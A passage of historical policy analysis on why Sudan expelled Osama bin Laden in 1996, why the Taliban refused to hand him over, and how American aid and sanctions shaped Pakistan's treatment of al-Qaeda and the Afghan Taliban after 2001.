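By mid-October the PKK had evacuated several camps in Iraq, according to Durmuş's *PKK takes small step but terror-free Türkiye still in progress* (2026). Later that month the speaker of parliament said that no foreign state or international organization needed to monitor the process (Hürriyet Daily News, *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament*). The National Security Council noted "tangible progress" when it met on 26 November, but Hürriyet Daily News' *Security council reaffirms 'terror-free Türkiye' commitment* mentions no finding that the PKK had disarmed. Parliament's own monitoring committee first met on 4 December. Fifteen of its 19 members attended and two opposition parties boycotted it, according to the Egyptian newspaper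 Veto's *Turkey Begins Executive Steps to Disarm the Kurdistan Workers' Party* (2026).

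## Sudan, the Taliban and bin Laden, 1996–2001

In May 1996 Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden, the wealthy Saudi who led al-Qaeda, after sheltering him for five years, and he flew to Afghanistan. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that was then conquering the country, refused to give him up, and an American-led war drove them from power in late 2001. Sudan and the Taliban both faced sanctions over the militants they sheltered, as well as pressure from the United States and Saudi Arabia.

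### Why Sudan wanted him gone

Bin Laden had come at the urging of Hassan al-Turabi, whose National Islamic Front belonged to the coalition that had seized power in Sudan in 1989. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, bin Laden agreed to help the government fight separatists in the south and to build some roads. In return, he could run his businesses from Sudan and prepare for jihad there. His construction company built a highway from Khartoum, the capital, to the Red Sea, while al-Qaeda's men used his other companies to buy weapons and explosives.

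Turabi's guests made Sudan many enemies. The United States named it a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, which brought economic sanctions. Egypt, Syria, Jordan and even Libya, all targets of groups Sudan sheltered, also pressed Sudan. President Omar al-Bashir, a general, had never been fully under Turabi's control, and as the pressure grew, his supporters began to displace Turabi's.

In June 1995 members of an Egyptian group tried to kill Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak during his visit to Ethiopia. Sudan had sheltered them, and bin Laden had helped them. When Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, the UN Security Council criticized it and then, in April 1996, imposed sanctions, mostly limits on Sudan's diplomats and on travel by its officials.

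By then bin Laden had less to offer. International pressure had hurt Sudan's currency, some of his companies were short of money, and he was cutting his spending. The Sudanese government also told him it would yield to Libya's demand to stop sheltering Libyan militants. He had to send his Libyan followers away, and several quit al-Qaeda in anger.

In February 1996, Sudanese officials started asking foreign governments what would ease the pressure. The UN sanctions came two months later, so they cannot have started the change, although the prospect of them may have.

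### The disputed offer

Sudan's defense minister, Fatih Erwa, went to Washington for talks that winter and spring. American officials tested him with eight demands. According to *Diplomacy*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, only one concerned bin Laden, and it was just for intelligence about his contacts in Sudan. The American ambassador, Timothy Carney, separately encouraged Sudan to expel bin Laden.

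Erwa later claimed that Sudan had offered to hand bin Laden over to the United States. President Bill Clinton seemed to confirm this in a February 2002 speech, saying he had turned the offer down because there was no indictment, as The Washington Times (2004) reported. He later told the 9/11 Commission that he had misspoken. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, concludes that there is "no credible evidence" of an offer. Carney had instructions only to push for expulsion, and he had no legal basis to ask for more because no American court had charged bin Laden.

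Sudan offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis would pardon him. The Saudis, who had revoked his citizenship by 1994, wanted him out of Sudan but would not take him back. The United States also asked other countries hostile to bin Laden whether they would take him. One was apparently interested, but he was never sent there.

The Americans never asked Sudan to surrender bin Laden to them, so it is hard to say whether it would have agreed. Samuel Berger, then Clinton's deputy national security adviser, and Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, both said that the lack of an American indictment made no difference, because Sudan would never have given him to a hostile country. Clarke added that if Sudan had been serious, the United States would have worked something out. They may well be right, but both had a reason to play down a missed chance, and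 the Sudanese had a reason to invent one.

### Departure without custody

Bin Laden left Sudan on 19 May 1996 in a leased jet, after arranging safe passage with the Sudanese government. The jet stopped to refuel in the United Arab Emirates. Dozens of his men followed on later flights. About two days after he left, Sudan told the United States that he had gone. The Commission's staff could not establish whether any American official had considered intercepting him.

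Leaving Sudan hurt al-Qaeda. Sudan canceled the registration of bin Laden's main businesses and, according to a senior al-Qaeda prisoner, seized everything he owned there. Many members drifted away. The 9/11 Commission thought losing Sudan was a large part of the reason al-Qaeda carried out no major attack of its own until 1998.

However, bin Laden was still free, and he still had most of his closest associates and a donor network he could rebuild. By American estimates, the camps he supported in Afghanistan trained 10,000 to 20,000 fighters between 1996 and September 2001. On 7 August 1998, about two years after Sudan expelled him, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people.

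Demanding that bin Laden leave Sudan was a poor choice because Sudan could fully comply and he would still be as free as before. Expulsion was enough for Turkey in 1998 because no other government would shelter Öcalan for long. In 1996 the United States had no charges against bin Laden and no country willing to hold him. He went to Afghanistan, which was in a civil war, and Pakistan, the outside power with the most influence there, did not object.

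When bin Laden left Sudan for Afghanistan in 1996, American officials knew him mainly as a financier of other people's attacks, so driving him away from his businesses made some sense. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit even considered the move a stroke of luck, because the agency still had contacts in Afghanistan who could watch him.

### A promise to the Saudis

Bin Laden landed in Jalalabad, a city in eastern Afghanistan controlled by a local council. The Taliban captured the city in September 1996 and became his hosts. He promised their leaders that he would be discreet, but in March 1997 he gave CNN an inflammatory interview. Mullah Omar, the Taliban's supreme leader, had him move to the southern city of Kandahar, probably to keep him under closer control. Bin Laden meanwhile spent large sums on the Taliban.

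American diplomats raised bin Laden's presence with the Taliban that same month. A senior Taliban official, Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, replied, "To where and how should he be expelled?", according to summaries of declassified cables in *The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias, 2004). He pointed out that Saudi Arabia had driven bin Laden out to Sudan, and Sudan had driven him out to Afghanistan. The United States did not have a good answer until it could put bin Laden on trial.

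A New York grand jury secretly indicted bin Laden in June 1998. The CIA had planned for Afghan tribesmen to seize him at his compound near Kandahar, but its leaders doubted the plan and dropped it that May. They turned instead to Saudi Arabia, which had just broken up a plot by his followers against American forces there. Crown Prince Abdullah promised an all-out secret effort to get the Taliban to expel bin Laden, so that the United States or another country could try him. Abdullah sent his intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, who apparently used both threats and inducements. Omar agreed that summer to expel bin Laden.

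After the embassy bombings, the United States fired cruise missiles on 20 August at camps near Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and at a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. The missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours.

Two days later Omar telephoned the State Department, the only time he is known to have spoken directly to an American official. He asked for proof against bin Laden, warned that the strikes would unite the Islamic world against the United States, and suggested that Clinton resign. He also said he was open to dialogue. Taliban delegates told William Milam, the American ambassador to Pakistan, that their culture forbade expelling someone who had sought refuge, but they asked what would happen to bin Laden in Saudi Arabia.

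In September Turki asked Omar whether he would keep his promise. Omar said no, and the two men shouted at each other. Saudi Arabia, one of only three governments that had recognized the Taliban, then suspended relations with them.

The American missile strikes may have ended the deal. Afterwards, two Taliban clerics issued a religious ruling that required Muslims to protect bin Laden, and giving him up would have looked like surrender to an American attack. But Omar had made no visible move to expel him before the strikes, and he may never have meant to.

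The United States bombed a plant in Khartoum that it suspected of making an ingredient for nerve gas with bin Laden's money. The suspicion was based on a soil sample that no independent evidence has backed up. Sudan had made bin Laden leave two years before the strike. Whether Omar drew a lesson from this is unknown, but bombing a country that had complied gave others little incentive to do the same.

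### What the Taliban told the Americans

The cables often contradict each other. In September 1998 the Taliban's envoy to the UN, Abdul Hakim Mujahid, said that 80 percent of Taliban officials opposed sheltering bin Laden and that very few Afghans wanted him there. In October Wakil Ahmed, a close aide to Omar, told Milam that the Afghan people would overthrow the Taliban if they handed bin Laden over. Wakil's claim looks like an excuse. Mujahid also said that Omar himself was the main reason bin Laden stayed, which fits the rest of the evidence. The 9/11 Commission reports that Omar had executed at least one subordinate who opposed his policy.

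The Taliban proposed alternatives to expulsion that would have kept bin Laden in their hands. They invited the United States to submit evidence to their own supreme court, which found it insufficient in November 1998. Wakil then told American diplomats that the ruling had not really settled the matter. In October 1999 the Taliban suggested a trial by a panel of Islamic scholars, or monitoring of bin Laden in Afghanistan by the UN or the Organization of the Islamic Conference. *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004), published by the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, describes a State Department summary that lists the offers. Monitoring would have met Ehsan's objection that there was nowhere to send bin Laden, but it would also have depended on the Taliban's word, which had proved unreliable. They had assured the Americans that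 bin Laden would stay away from the press, yet in December 1998 he gave interviews calling for the killing of American civilians. A Taliban representative said bin Laden had tricked them.

Common Dreams' *Taliban Regime Pressed bin Laden on anti-U.S. Terror* (2010) argues that after 1998 Omar kept bin Laden in strict isolation to stop him from plotting against the United States, and that Omar was not complicit in the attacks of 2001. The Observer Research Foundation (2004) offers some support for this, quoting the Commission's finding that in the summer of 2001 Omar opposed attacking the United States, and that several senior al-Qaeda figures thought they should follow him. Yet bin Laden went ahead from Omar's territory. An embassy cable of December 1998, which the National Security Archive (2009) published, also suggests a closer alliance. It reported that Omar was moving toward pan-Islamism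 and might be falling under bin Laden's influence. Omar may have disliked the attacks on the United States, but he never closed the camps.

### Sanctions and warnings

In July 1999 Clinton put the Taliban under American sanctions. These froze more than $34 million in American banks, plus $215 million in gold and $2 million in deposits belonging to the Afghan central bank, according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004). In October the UN Security Council added sanctions in Resolution 1267, which restricted flights by Taliban aircraft and froze Taliban funds abroad.

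For a few weeks the pressure seemed to be working. Before the UN sanctions took effect in November, Omar reshuffled his ministers and hinted that bin Laden might leave. American officials discussed whether the Taliban wanted a way to save face, and Clarke's staff guessed that bin Laden would go to Somalia if he left. But at the end of the year the Taliban's council of ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden.

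The United States also offered the Taliban assurances. In September 2000 Milam told a Taliban official that the United States "was not out to destroy the Taliban" and that without bin Laden the two sides could have a different kind of relationship. Gearan (2005), in *Envoy Urged Osama's Expulsion Before 9/11*, reported that an American diplomat also promised an end to international sanctions if the Taliban expelled bin Laden. This was close to a complete bargain, because the United States had reduced its demand to bin Laden's departure and tied the punishment to that demand alone.

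On 12 October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the American destroyer *Cole* in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. The United States had warned the Taliban since 1998 that it would hold them responsible for bin Laden's attacks. Bin Laden expected retaliation, cleared out his compound and slept in a different house each night, but the United States did not strike. Clarke drafted an ultimatum that threatened to use force against the Taliban themselves and to help the Northern Alliance, their main enemy in the civil war. Clinton never issued it. He and Berger told the Commission that they were waiting for the CIA and FBI to say definitely who was responsible. George Tenet, the CIA's director, was surprised to hear this and said nobody had told him.

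In December 2000 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1333, which again called for bin Laden's expulsion and barred all countries from giving the Taliban arms or military help. The Americans meant the embargo to hurt the Taliban's war against the Northern Alliance, which they thought the Taliban cared about most. But weapons kept crossing the border from Pakistan, the Taliban's chief supplier.

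Under the new president, George W. Bush, American envoys repeated the old demands and warnings. In February 2001 the Taliban hinted that they might trade bin Laden for recognition. One of their representatives told the Americans that the Taliban "wished your missiles had hit him." On 10 September senior officials in Washington agreed on a three-phase plan that would start with an envoy giving the Taliban one more chance and end with a covert attempt to topple them.

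### The refusal after 11 September

Al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001 made war close to certain. The 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* (2004) describes the ultimatum that the State Department proposed. The Taliban would have 24 to 48 hours to produce bin Laden and his deputies and shut down al-Qaeda's camps, or the United States would use all necessary means to destroy the terrorist infrastructure. The department did not expect the Taliban to comply, and Bush was already planning for ground troops when he ordered the ultimatum on 17 September.

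Pakistan, which had just agreed to support the United States, sent a delegation to deliver the message. The Taliban's representative in New York told The Washington Times (2001) that he was sure his leaders would not sacrifice the Afghan people to protect one man. Omar had already said in a radio speech that handing over bin Laden would not spare Afghanistan from attack, according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Demands Taliban Hand Over Bin Laden*. A council of clerics in Kabul then advised that bin Laden should leave voluntarily at an appropriate time, and threatened holy war if the United States attacked. StrategyPage's *Afghanistan* (2001) described this as part concession and part stalling tactic. The advice came too late to satisfy anyone, and the Taliban lost Kabul in November.

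### Why Sudan gave way and the Taliban did not

Sudan's government wanted foreign trade and international acceptance, and the people in Khartoum who felt the pressure of sanctions were gaining power. Many Taliban officials also wanted recognition, and said so from 1997 on, but those who felt the pressure ran the foreign ministry and could only report what Omar thought. Omar made the decision, and he was unconcerned about foreign commerce and refused to meet non-Muslims. Sanctions therefore put heavy pressure on Sudan's government but little on him.

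Bin Laden also became less valuable to Sudan's government and more valuable to the Taliban. In Sudan he was running out of money, his patron was losing influence, and the government could seize his property once he left. In Afghanistan donors made him rich again, and he shared the money with the Taliban, who had few other allies.

The harm from acting, A, was also greater for Omar than for Bashir. Bashir had to ease out bin Laden, who no longer felt safe in Sudan and helped arrange his own departure. Omar claimed to lead a purely Islamic state, and most of his followers lived by Pashtun custom, which obliges a host to protect a guest. Giving up bin Laden would have meant handing a famous Muslim fighter to a Christian power. Omar probably exaggerated the danger of an uprising, but surrendering bin Laden would have damaged his religious authority.

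The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Taliban, because the United States often asked more of them than of Sudan, which only had to expel bin Laden. The Taliban were usually told that he must face trial, and the Commission's accounts differ over whether Bill Richardson, the American ambassador to the UN, asked them in April 1998 to expel bin Laden or to hand him to the United States. The Taliban could reasonably have wondered whether expelling him would be enough.

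The Taliban arguably never faced a serious offer or a serious threat. The offers were weak. After a Pakistani official recommended buying bin Laden, two State Department officials suggested asking the Saudis to pay $250 million for him, but Clarke objected to giving a "heinous" regime that much money, and the idea went no further. Nobody made a firm offer of recognition. The United States delivered over thirty messages about bin Laden between 1996 and the summer of 2001 but struck only once. Clarke wanted repeated strikes after August 1998, but the Pentagon saw no point in firing expensive missiles at primitive camps, and others feared that every miss would make bin Laden more popular. Bush told the Commission that he had not been told of the earlier warnings. Syria had similarly disregarded Turkey's empty threats before 1998.

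Omar's refusal to give up bin Laden in September 2001 shows little about how he would have answered an equally credible threat in 1999 or 2000, when the United States could still have called off an attack. By September 2001, he thought an attack was almost certain whether or not he complied. Complying would have meant losing bin Laden and his own standing while gaining nothing.

More money or trade would probably not have persuaded Omar, who cared little for either. A real threat to his war against the Northern Alliance was more likely to work, because he needed to win that war to rule the whole country. Pakistan could have posed such a threat by cutting off his arms and fuel, but Washington had little to offer in exchange. American law barred most aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear weapons and its 1999 military coup. The State Department also feared that harsher sanctions would bankrupt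 a nuclear-armed country. Pakistan kept supplying the Taliban until September 2001.

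## American pressure on Pakistan after 2001

Pakistan was the Taliban's chief supplier until September 2001, but three days after the attacks on New York and Washington it agreed to stop supporting them. Over the next five years it captured hundreds of al-Qaeda suspects, including the man who had planned the attacks. Meanwhile, the leaders of the Afghan Taliban lived in Pakistani cities, and the Haqqani network, an especially capable Afghan insurgent group, fought American troops from Pakistan's tribal areas along the border. By 2018 the United States had given Pakistan about $34 billion in aid and reimbursements. The Taliban still had sanctuary in Pakistan when they retook Kabul in 2021.

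### The seven demands

On 12 September 2001 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage met Mahmoud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), who was visiting Washington. According to cables published by the National Security Archive, Armitage told him that Pakistan faced "a black-and-white choice, with no grey." The next day he gave Ahmed seven demands for General Pervez Musharraf, who had ruled Pakistan since a 1999 coup. Musharraf's memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006), published while he was still president, describes what he granted.

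| American demand | Musharraf's account of his answer |
|---|---|
| Stop al-Qaeda at the border, intercept arms and end all logistical support for bin Laden | Accepted |
| Give blanket overflight and landing rights | A narrow flight corridor, far from sensitive sites |
| Give access to naval ports, air bases and strategic places on the border | Two bases, only for logistics and aircraft recovery |
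| Share intelligence and immigration records | Accepted |
| Condemn the attacks and curb support for terrorism at home | Accepted, though he called the second part "ludicrous" |
| Cut off fuel, military goods and volunteers going to the Taliban | Accepted |
| Break relations with the Taliban and help destroy al-Qaeda, if the evidence implicates bin Laden and the Taliban keep sheltering him | Accepted, though he thought breaking relations unrealistic |

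The American embassy reported at the time that Musharraf had accepted all seven points "without conditions," while raising security and technical issues that needed clarification. The two accounts are compatible if those clarifications produced the narrow corridor and the two bases. Musharraf also had reason to emphasize his refusals, because Pakistani critics accused him of giving in after a single telephone call.

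The demands suited a war in Afghanistan. They required Pakistan to stop al-Qaeda's members at the border, but not to stop or arrest the Taliban's. The seventh demand did require Pakistan to end its support for the Taliban, then the government in Kabul. After the Taliban lost Kabul and crossed into Pakistan, the list had no demand about them as specific as the one about al-Qaeda.

### Musharraf's reasoning

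Musharraf writes that he war-gamed the United States as an enemy and concluded that Pakistan could not hold out. The Americans would destroy its forces, its economy had no oil, and its people were too divided to fight together. India had already offered the Americans its bases and would gain an advantage in the dispute over Kashmir, which both countries claim. He also feared that the United States would use an invasion to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons. If he cooperated, he could expect relief from debt and sanctions and an end to the isolation that followed Pakistan's nuclear tests.

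He weighed all this against a Taliban government that was going to lose anyway. "Were they worth committing suicide over?" he asks. He expected protests, mainly in the northwest, but thought that Punjab, the country's largest province, would accept the decision. In terms of the inequality, the punishment would have been enormous and was likely, the reward was substantial, and the Taliban's value was falling daily.

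Musharraf writes in his memoir that Ahmed told him Armitage had threatened to bomb Pakistan "back to the Stone Age." When the memoir came out, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Armitage denied threatening to bomb Pakistan. Musharraf says the remark did not influence him, which is plausible because he already expected a violent American reaction.

President Pervez Musharraf explained his policy to the country on 19 September 2001, in a speech published by MEMRI, an American organization that translates Middle Eastern and South Asian media. He said a wrong decision would harm Pakistan's sovereignty, its economy, its nuclear and missile forces, and the Kashmir cause. He also said he had tried to persuade world leaders not to impose sanctions on the Taliban. He compared his choice to a truce that the Prophet Muhammad had signed with his enemies in Mecca, a city the Muslims later conquered.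 Listeners who sympathized with the Taliban could take this to mean that the new policy was temporary.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argued early on that Musharraf had made a tactical move to limit his losses without fundamentally changing Pakistan's policy. By his own account, Musharraf dropped the Taliban because they were about to fall, but he still wanted a friendly government in Kabul. That autumn Secretary of State Colin Powell told President Bush that Musharraf feared the Northern Alliance would occupy the city, according to a memorandum in another National Security Archive collection. Pakistan regarded the Alliance as a client of India, Russia and Iran. After the Alliance took Kabul in November, the Taliban became useful to Pakistan again.

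### The al-Qaeda captures

By 2006, Musharraf writes, Pakistan had captured 689 al-Qaeda suspects and handed 369 of them to the United States. The best-known captures were these:

- **Abu Zubaydah**, a Palestinian who recruited and trained fighters, in March 2002. Pakistani agents raided thirteen sites in three cities on the same night, with the CIA helping to locate them, and arrested 27 other foreigners.
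- **Ramzi bin al-Shibh**, who had wired money to the hijackers, in Karachi on 11 September 2002, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Top 5 Al Qaeda-linked militants Pakistan has captured*.
- **Khalid Sheikh Mohammed**, who had planned the attacks of 2001, in Rawalpindi on 1 March 2003. Pakistan questioned him for three days and then handed him over.
- **Abu Faraj al-Libbi**, whom The Washington Institute's *A Major Blow to al-Qaeda* (2005) calls the group's third-ranking leader, after a shootout near Peshawar in May 2005.

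These men were foreigners, and no part of the Pakistani state had much use for them. Musharraf's policy was to offer prisoners to their home countries first and, when those countries refused, as they usually did, to hand them to the United States. The CIA also paid bounties, which he says totaled millions of dollars. The Americans could count the prisoners and took custody of them, so Pakistan could not easily fake compliance or reverse it.

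Cooperating with the United States was dangerous for Pakistan's leaders. Militants twice tried to kill Musharraf in December 2003. In June 2004 gunmen ambushed the army's commander in Karachi and killed several of his guards, and in July a suicide bomber killed the driver of Shaukat Aziz, the finance minister. The attacks made it riskier to act against al-Qaeda and its Pakistani allies, but they also meant that al-Qaeda was clearly doing the government more harm than good.

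### The sanctuary that remained

Pakistan did far less about the Afghan insurgents. In August 2007 Musharraf said there was "no doubt Afghan militants are supported from Pakistan soil," as the National Security Archive noted. The Taliban's leadership council took its name from Quetta, a provincial capital with a large army garrison, and other leaders lived in Karachi. The Haqqani network, led by Jalaluddin Haqqani and his son Sirajuddin, was based in the tribal district of North Waziristan.

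It is harder to establish whether Pakistan merely tolerated these groups or helped them. *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*, a May 2012 survey by the US Congressional Research Service, reports that American officials repeatedly accused the ISI of giving Afghan insurgents money, supplies and planning advice. In 2011 the CIA told Pakistan about two bomb factories in the tribal areas, and Pakistani troops found both abandoned. The same thing then happened at two more. The Pakistani army denied tipping anyone off and said some of the American intelligence was wrong. A leaked NATO report, based on thousands of interrogations, described regular meetings between ISI officers and senior Taliban leaders, but prisoners' accounts can be unreliable and NATO officials played the report down.

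In early 2010, the ISI and the CIA jointly captured Mullah Abdul Ghani Baradar, the Taliban's top military commander, in Karachi. Some observers thought Pakistan wanted to help peace talks by removing an obstacle, while others suspected it wanted to stop Taliban leaders from negotiating without its permission. In either case, the ISI was able to reach the Taliban's leadership, which suggests how much Pakistan could do when it chose to.

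Where Pakistan would not act, the United States launched drone strikes, 118 of them in 2010 by one count. Most observers believed that Pakistan quietly allowed the strikes, and sometimes supplied intelligence for them, while protesting in public. The strikes killed many militants, including dozens of commanders, and independent estimates of civilian deaths by 2012 ranged from 145 to 535. But the great majority of the strikes hit the tribal areas, and they hardly affected the Taliban leaders in Quetta and Karachi.

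### What the United States paid

Three Congressional Research Service tables break down American aid and military reimbursements to Pakistan by category. Kronstadt's *Direct Overt U.S. Aid and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2011* (2010) is the source for the years to 2008, *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2015* (2014) for the next five, and *Direct Overt U.S. Aid Appropriations for and Military Reimbursements to Pakistan, FY2002-FY2020* (2019) for the rest. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and years are American fiscal years, which end in September. The 2014 table's reimbursements for 2013 were incomplete, so the 2013 reimbursement figure here is the 2019 table's total through 2013 minus the 2014 table's total through 2012.

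| Fiscal year | Security aid | Economic aid | Military reimbursements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–04 | 548 | 1,224 | 3,121 | 4,893 |
| 2005 | 349 | 388 | 964 | 1,701 |
| 2006 | 398 | 539 | 862 | 1,799 |
| 2007 | 396 | 576 | 731 | 1,703 |
| 2008 | 517 | 507 | 1,019 | 2,043 |
| 2009 | 989 | 1,366 | 685 | 3,040 |
| 2010 | 1,236 | 1,769 | 1,499 | 4,504 |
| 2011 | 1,277 | 1,186 | 1,118 | 3,581 |
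| 2012 | 849 | 1,067 | 688 | 2,604 |
| 2013 | 361 | 834 | 1,438 | 2,633 |
| 2014 | 371 | 608 | 1,198 | 2,177 |
| 2015 | 343 | 561 | 700 | 1,604 |
| 2016 | 322 | 331 | 550 | 1,203 |
| 2017 | 305 | 285 | 0 | 590 |
| 2018 | 23 | 84 | 0 | 108 |
| **All years** | **8,284** | **11,326** | **14,573** | **34,183** |

The largest category of American funding for Pakistan was Coalition Support Funds, a program through which the Pentagon repaid Pakistan for what it spent supporting American-led operations. These repayments were technically not aid. The program therefore paid for deploying troops, whether or not they went after the groups that worried Washington most.

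Congress began attaching conditions to American funding for Pakistan in 2007, but from 2008 to 2016 presidents used their authority to waive conditions on national security grounds (Kronstadt, 2023, *Pakistan and U.S.-Pakistan Relations*). Pakistan's generals therefore had some reason to treat the conditions as a formality.

Congress then placed a condition on part of the money that the administration could not waive. For fiscal 2015 it authorized up to $1 billion in reimbursements but withheld $300 million until the administration certified that Pakistan was acting against the Haqqani network. For 2016 it withheld $350 million out of $900 million. The administration never issued the certifications, and Pakistan received only the remainder, $700 million and $550 million. The penalty was well designed because it tied a known sum to a single demand, but $350 million a year was a small sum to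 a government that counted on the Haqqanis for influence in Kabul.

### The ruptures of 2011

In January 2011 Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor, shot dead two men in Lahore who he said were robbing him. Pakistan held him until March, when the victims' families received a pledge of $2.3 million. On 2 May American commandos killed bin Laden in Abbottabad, half a mile from Pakistan's leading military academy. Either Pakistani officials had helped hide him or the security services had failed badly. The United States reportedly found no conclusive evidence that the government had known. The raid humiliated the army, which cut the number of American trainers in the country.

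In July 2011 the Obama administration suspended up to $800 million in security assistance. It gave technical reasons: the trainers who were to accompany some of the equipment had left, and Pakistan was slow to issue visas. Observers took the suspension as a warning, but it came with no stated terms for what Pakistan had to do about the Haqqanis to get the money back. A Pakistani army spokesman said the suspension would not affect operations. In September Pakistan announced the arrest of three senior al-Qaeda men near Quetta with the CIA's technical help, but it took no action in North Waziristan.

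That same month a Haqqani truck bomb wounded 77 American soldiers, and gunmen attacked the American embassy in Kabul for twenty hours. Admiral Mike Mullen, the top American military officer, had worked for years to build a relationship with Pakistan's army chief. He now told the Senate that the Haqqani network "acts as a veritable arm" of the ISI. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said the United States would do whatever was necessary to protect its troops. But President Obama said the intelligence on the relationship was less clear than he would like, which made the threat less credible. Pakistan denied the accusations and again declined to attack the Haqqanis.

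### Pakistan closes the road

Afghanistan is landlocked, so much of the supplies for NATO's forces there arrived by ship in Karachi and continued by truck. On 26 November 2011, American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at two border posts near Salala, after fire from the posts had hit American troops who thought they were facing insurgents. Pakistan responded by putting pressure on the United States. It closed the road to NATO, evicted the Americans from Shamsi, one of the two bases Musharraf had let them use, and demanded an apology.

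Pakistan also asked to raise the fee for each truck from a token $250 to over $5,000, on a route that carried some 600 trucks a day, according to The Soufan Center, an American research organization. The two leading members of the Senate Armed Services Committee called the higher fee unacceptable, and one reportedly called it extortion.

The closure hurt less than either side had expected, because the United States had been preparing for it. Militants had begun attacking the convoys systematically in 2008, and Pakistan had briefly closed the road before. The Pentagon responded by building up a northern route through Russia and Central Asia. By the time of the closure, the roads through Pakistan carried just under a third of NATO's cargo, The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported. A Senate committee put the share of American non-military supplies at 29 percent (Imtiaz 2011, *Only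 29% of non-military US supplies go through Pakistan*). But the northern route took only non-lethal cargo, and flying goods in could cost ten times as much as trucking them. NATO would also need roads to take out perhaps 100,000 containers and 70,000 vehicles when it left.

Pakistan reopened the road in July 2012, after Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that the United States was sorry for the soldiers' deaths. The closure had been Pakistan's strongest leverage, but it gained only Clinton's statement. Pakistan dropped its demand for a higher fee, and Congress refused to reimburse it for the months of the closure. Even so, Washington did not take advantage of Pakistan's weaker position to press harder on the sanctuary. In September the administration waived that year's conditions on aid, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan* notes.

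### The suspension of 2018

On 1 January 2018 President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that the United States had "foolishly" given Pakistan more than $33 billion and received only "lies & deceit," a charge that the Federation of American Scientists (2018) called false. Days later his administration suspended most security aid. The suspension was a small threat by then because total payments had fallen from $4.5 billion in fiscal 2010 to $590 million in 2017. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates lent Pakistan billions of dollars in the following years. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States has the largest vote, agreed to a $6 billion rescue.

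Pakistan kept the supply road open this time, but it also continued to shelter the Taliban. Late in 2018 Trump asked Pakistan to help start talks with the group. Pakistan released Baradar, who became the Taliban's chief negotiator, and the talks led to a February 2020 agreement on withdrawing American troops. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that the United States credited Pakistan with assisting the talks, but that Pakistan allegedly went on sheltering Taliban members throughout. It is hard to attribute Pakistan's help to the suspension, because its army had for years wanted something close to a negotiated American departure that left the Taliban strong.

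### Why Pakistan treated the groups differently

Pakistan's rivalry with India explains most of the difference in how it treated al-Qaeda and the Haqqanis. Pakistan's generals wanted a government in Kabul that would not side with India, so that they would never face enemies on both borders. Unlike al-Qaeda, the Haqqanis could give them that, and the ISI had worked with Jalaluddin Haqqani since the 1980s, when he was fighting the Soviet army with American support. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) observed that Pakistan's hostility was directed at India, not the United States, and that occasional cooperation let Pakistan escape the consequences of its lapses.

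American policy made the Taliban more valuable to Pakistan. The United States offered civil nuclear cooperation to India but not to Pakistan. In June 2011 Obama announced plans to withdraw troops from Afghanistan, and in October Afghanistan signed a partnership with India. The United States was asking Pakistan to give up its Afghan allies while its withdrawal plans indicated roughly when Pakistan would need them. Little could have reduced the Taliban's value to Pakistan short of a settlement over Kashmir, which the United States could not deliver, or limits on India's role in Afghanistan, which it did not want.

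Pakistan also doubted that the United States would punish it severely. Until 2012 both governments thought the war depended on Pakistani roads. American officials feared, as they had before 2001, that a bankrupt Pakistan might lose control of its nuclear weapons. An attack in May 2011 gave them some reason to worry, when about six militants got into Pakistan's main naval air base and held out for sixteen hours. A month later Clinton told the Senate that dealing with Pakistan could be outrageous but that she saw no alternative (quoted in Kronstadt, *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*, 2011). Any sanction harsh enough to change the army's mind might also have broken the country, so the army could assume that the United States would not impose it.

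The political scientist Navin Bapat blames the aid itself, arguing in a 2011 article in the *Journal of Peace Research* that a government which receives military aid because terrorists operate on its soil will lose the aid once it disarms them. It therefore has a reason to leave them armed and to misrepresent how hard it is trying. In the inequality, aid that lasts as long as the group exists adds to V, the group's value to the host, although the donor intends it as R, the reward for complying. Bapat thinks such aid can still serve the donor, because it discourages the host from making its own peace with the group.

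Bapat's argument fits the reimbursements, which paid for campaigns rather than results. The bounties for al-Qaeda prisoners did pay for results, and Pakistan delivered the prisoners. Payments fell by about 98 percent between 2010 and 2018, but the Taliban's sanctuary remained. If aid had been Pakistan's main reason for protecting the Taliban, it should have lost interest in them as the payments fell. The incentive Bapat describes may have made Pakistan slower to act when payments were highest, but it cannot have been what kept the Taliban there.

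Pakistani officials answered that the army could not fight every group at once. From 2007 the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement seeking to overthrow the government, waged war on the state. The army deployed at least 150,000 troops in the west and lost more than 3,000 soldiers. Its offensives in Swat and South Waziristan in 2009 drove militants out, but outside Swat it struggled to hold the areas it had cleared. Officers feared that attacking the Haqqanis would unite the Afghan and Pakistani groups against them.

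Musharraf's memoir gives an example of how such groups could retaliate. Pakistan arrested Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group that fights India. Azhar feared that Pakistan would hand him to India, so he ordered attacks on foreigners and Christians. Azhar said he canceled the order once he was satisfied that he would stay in Pakistan, but one of his followers carried out the attacks anyway.

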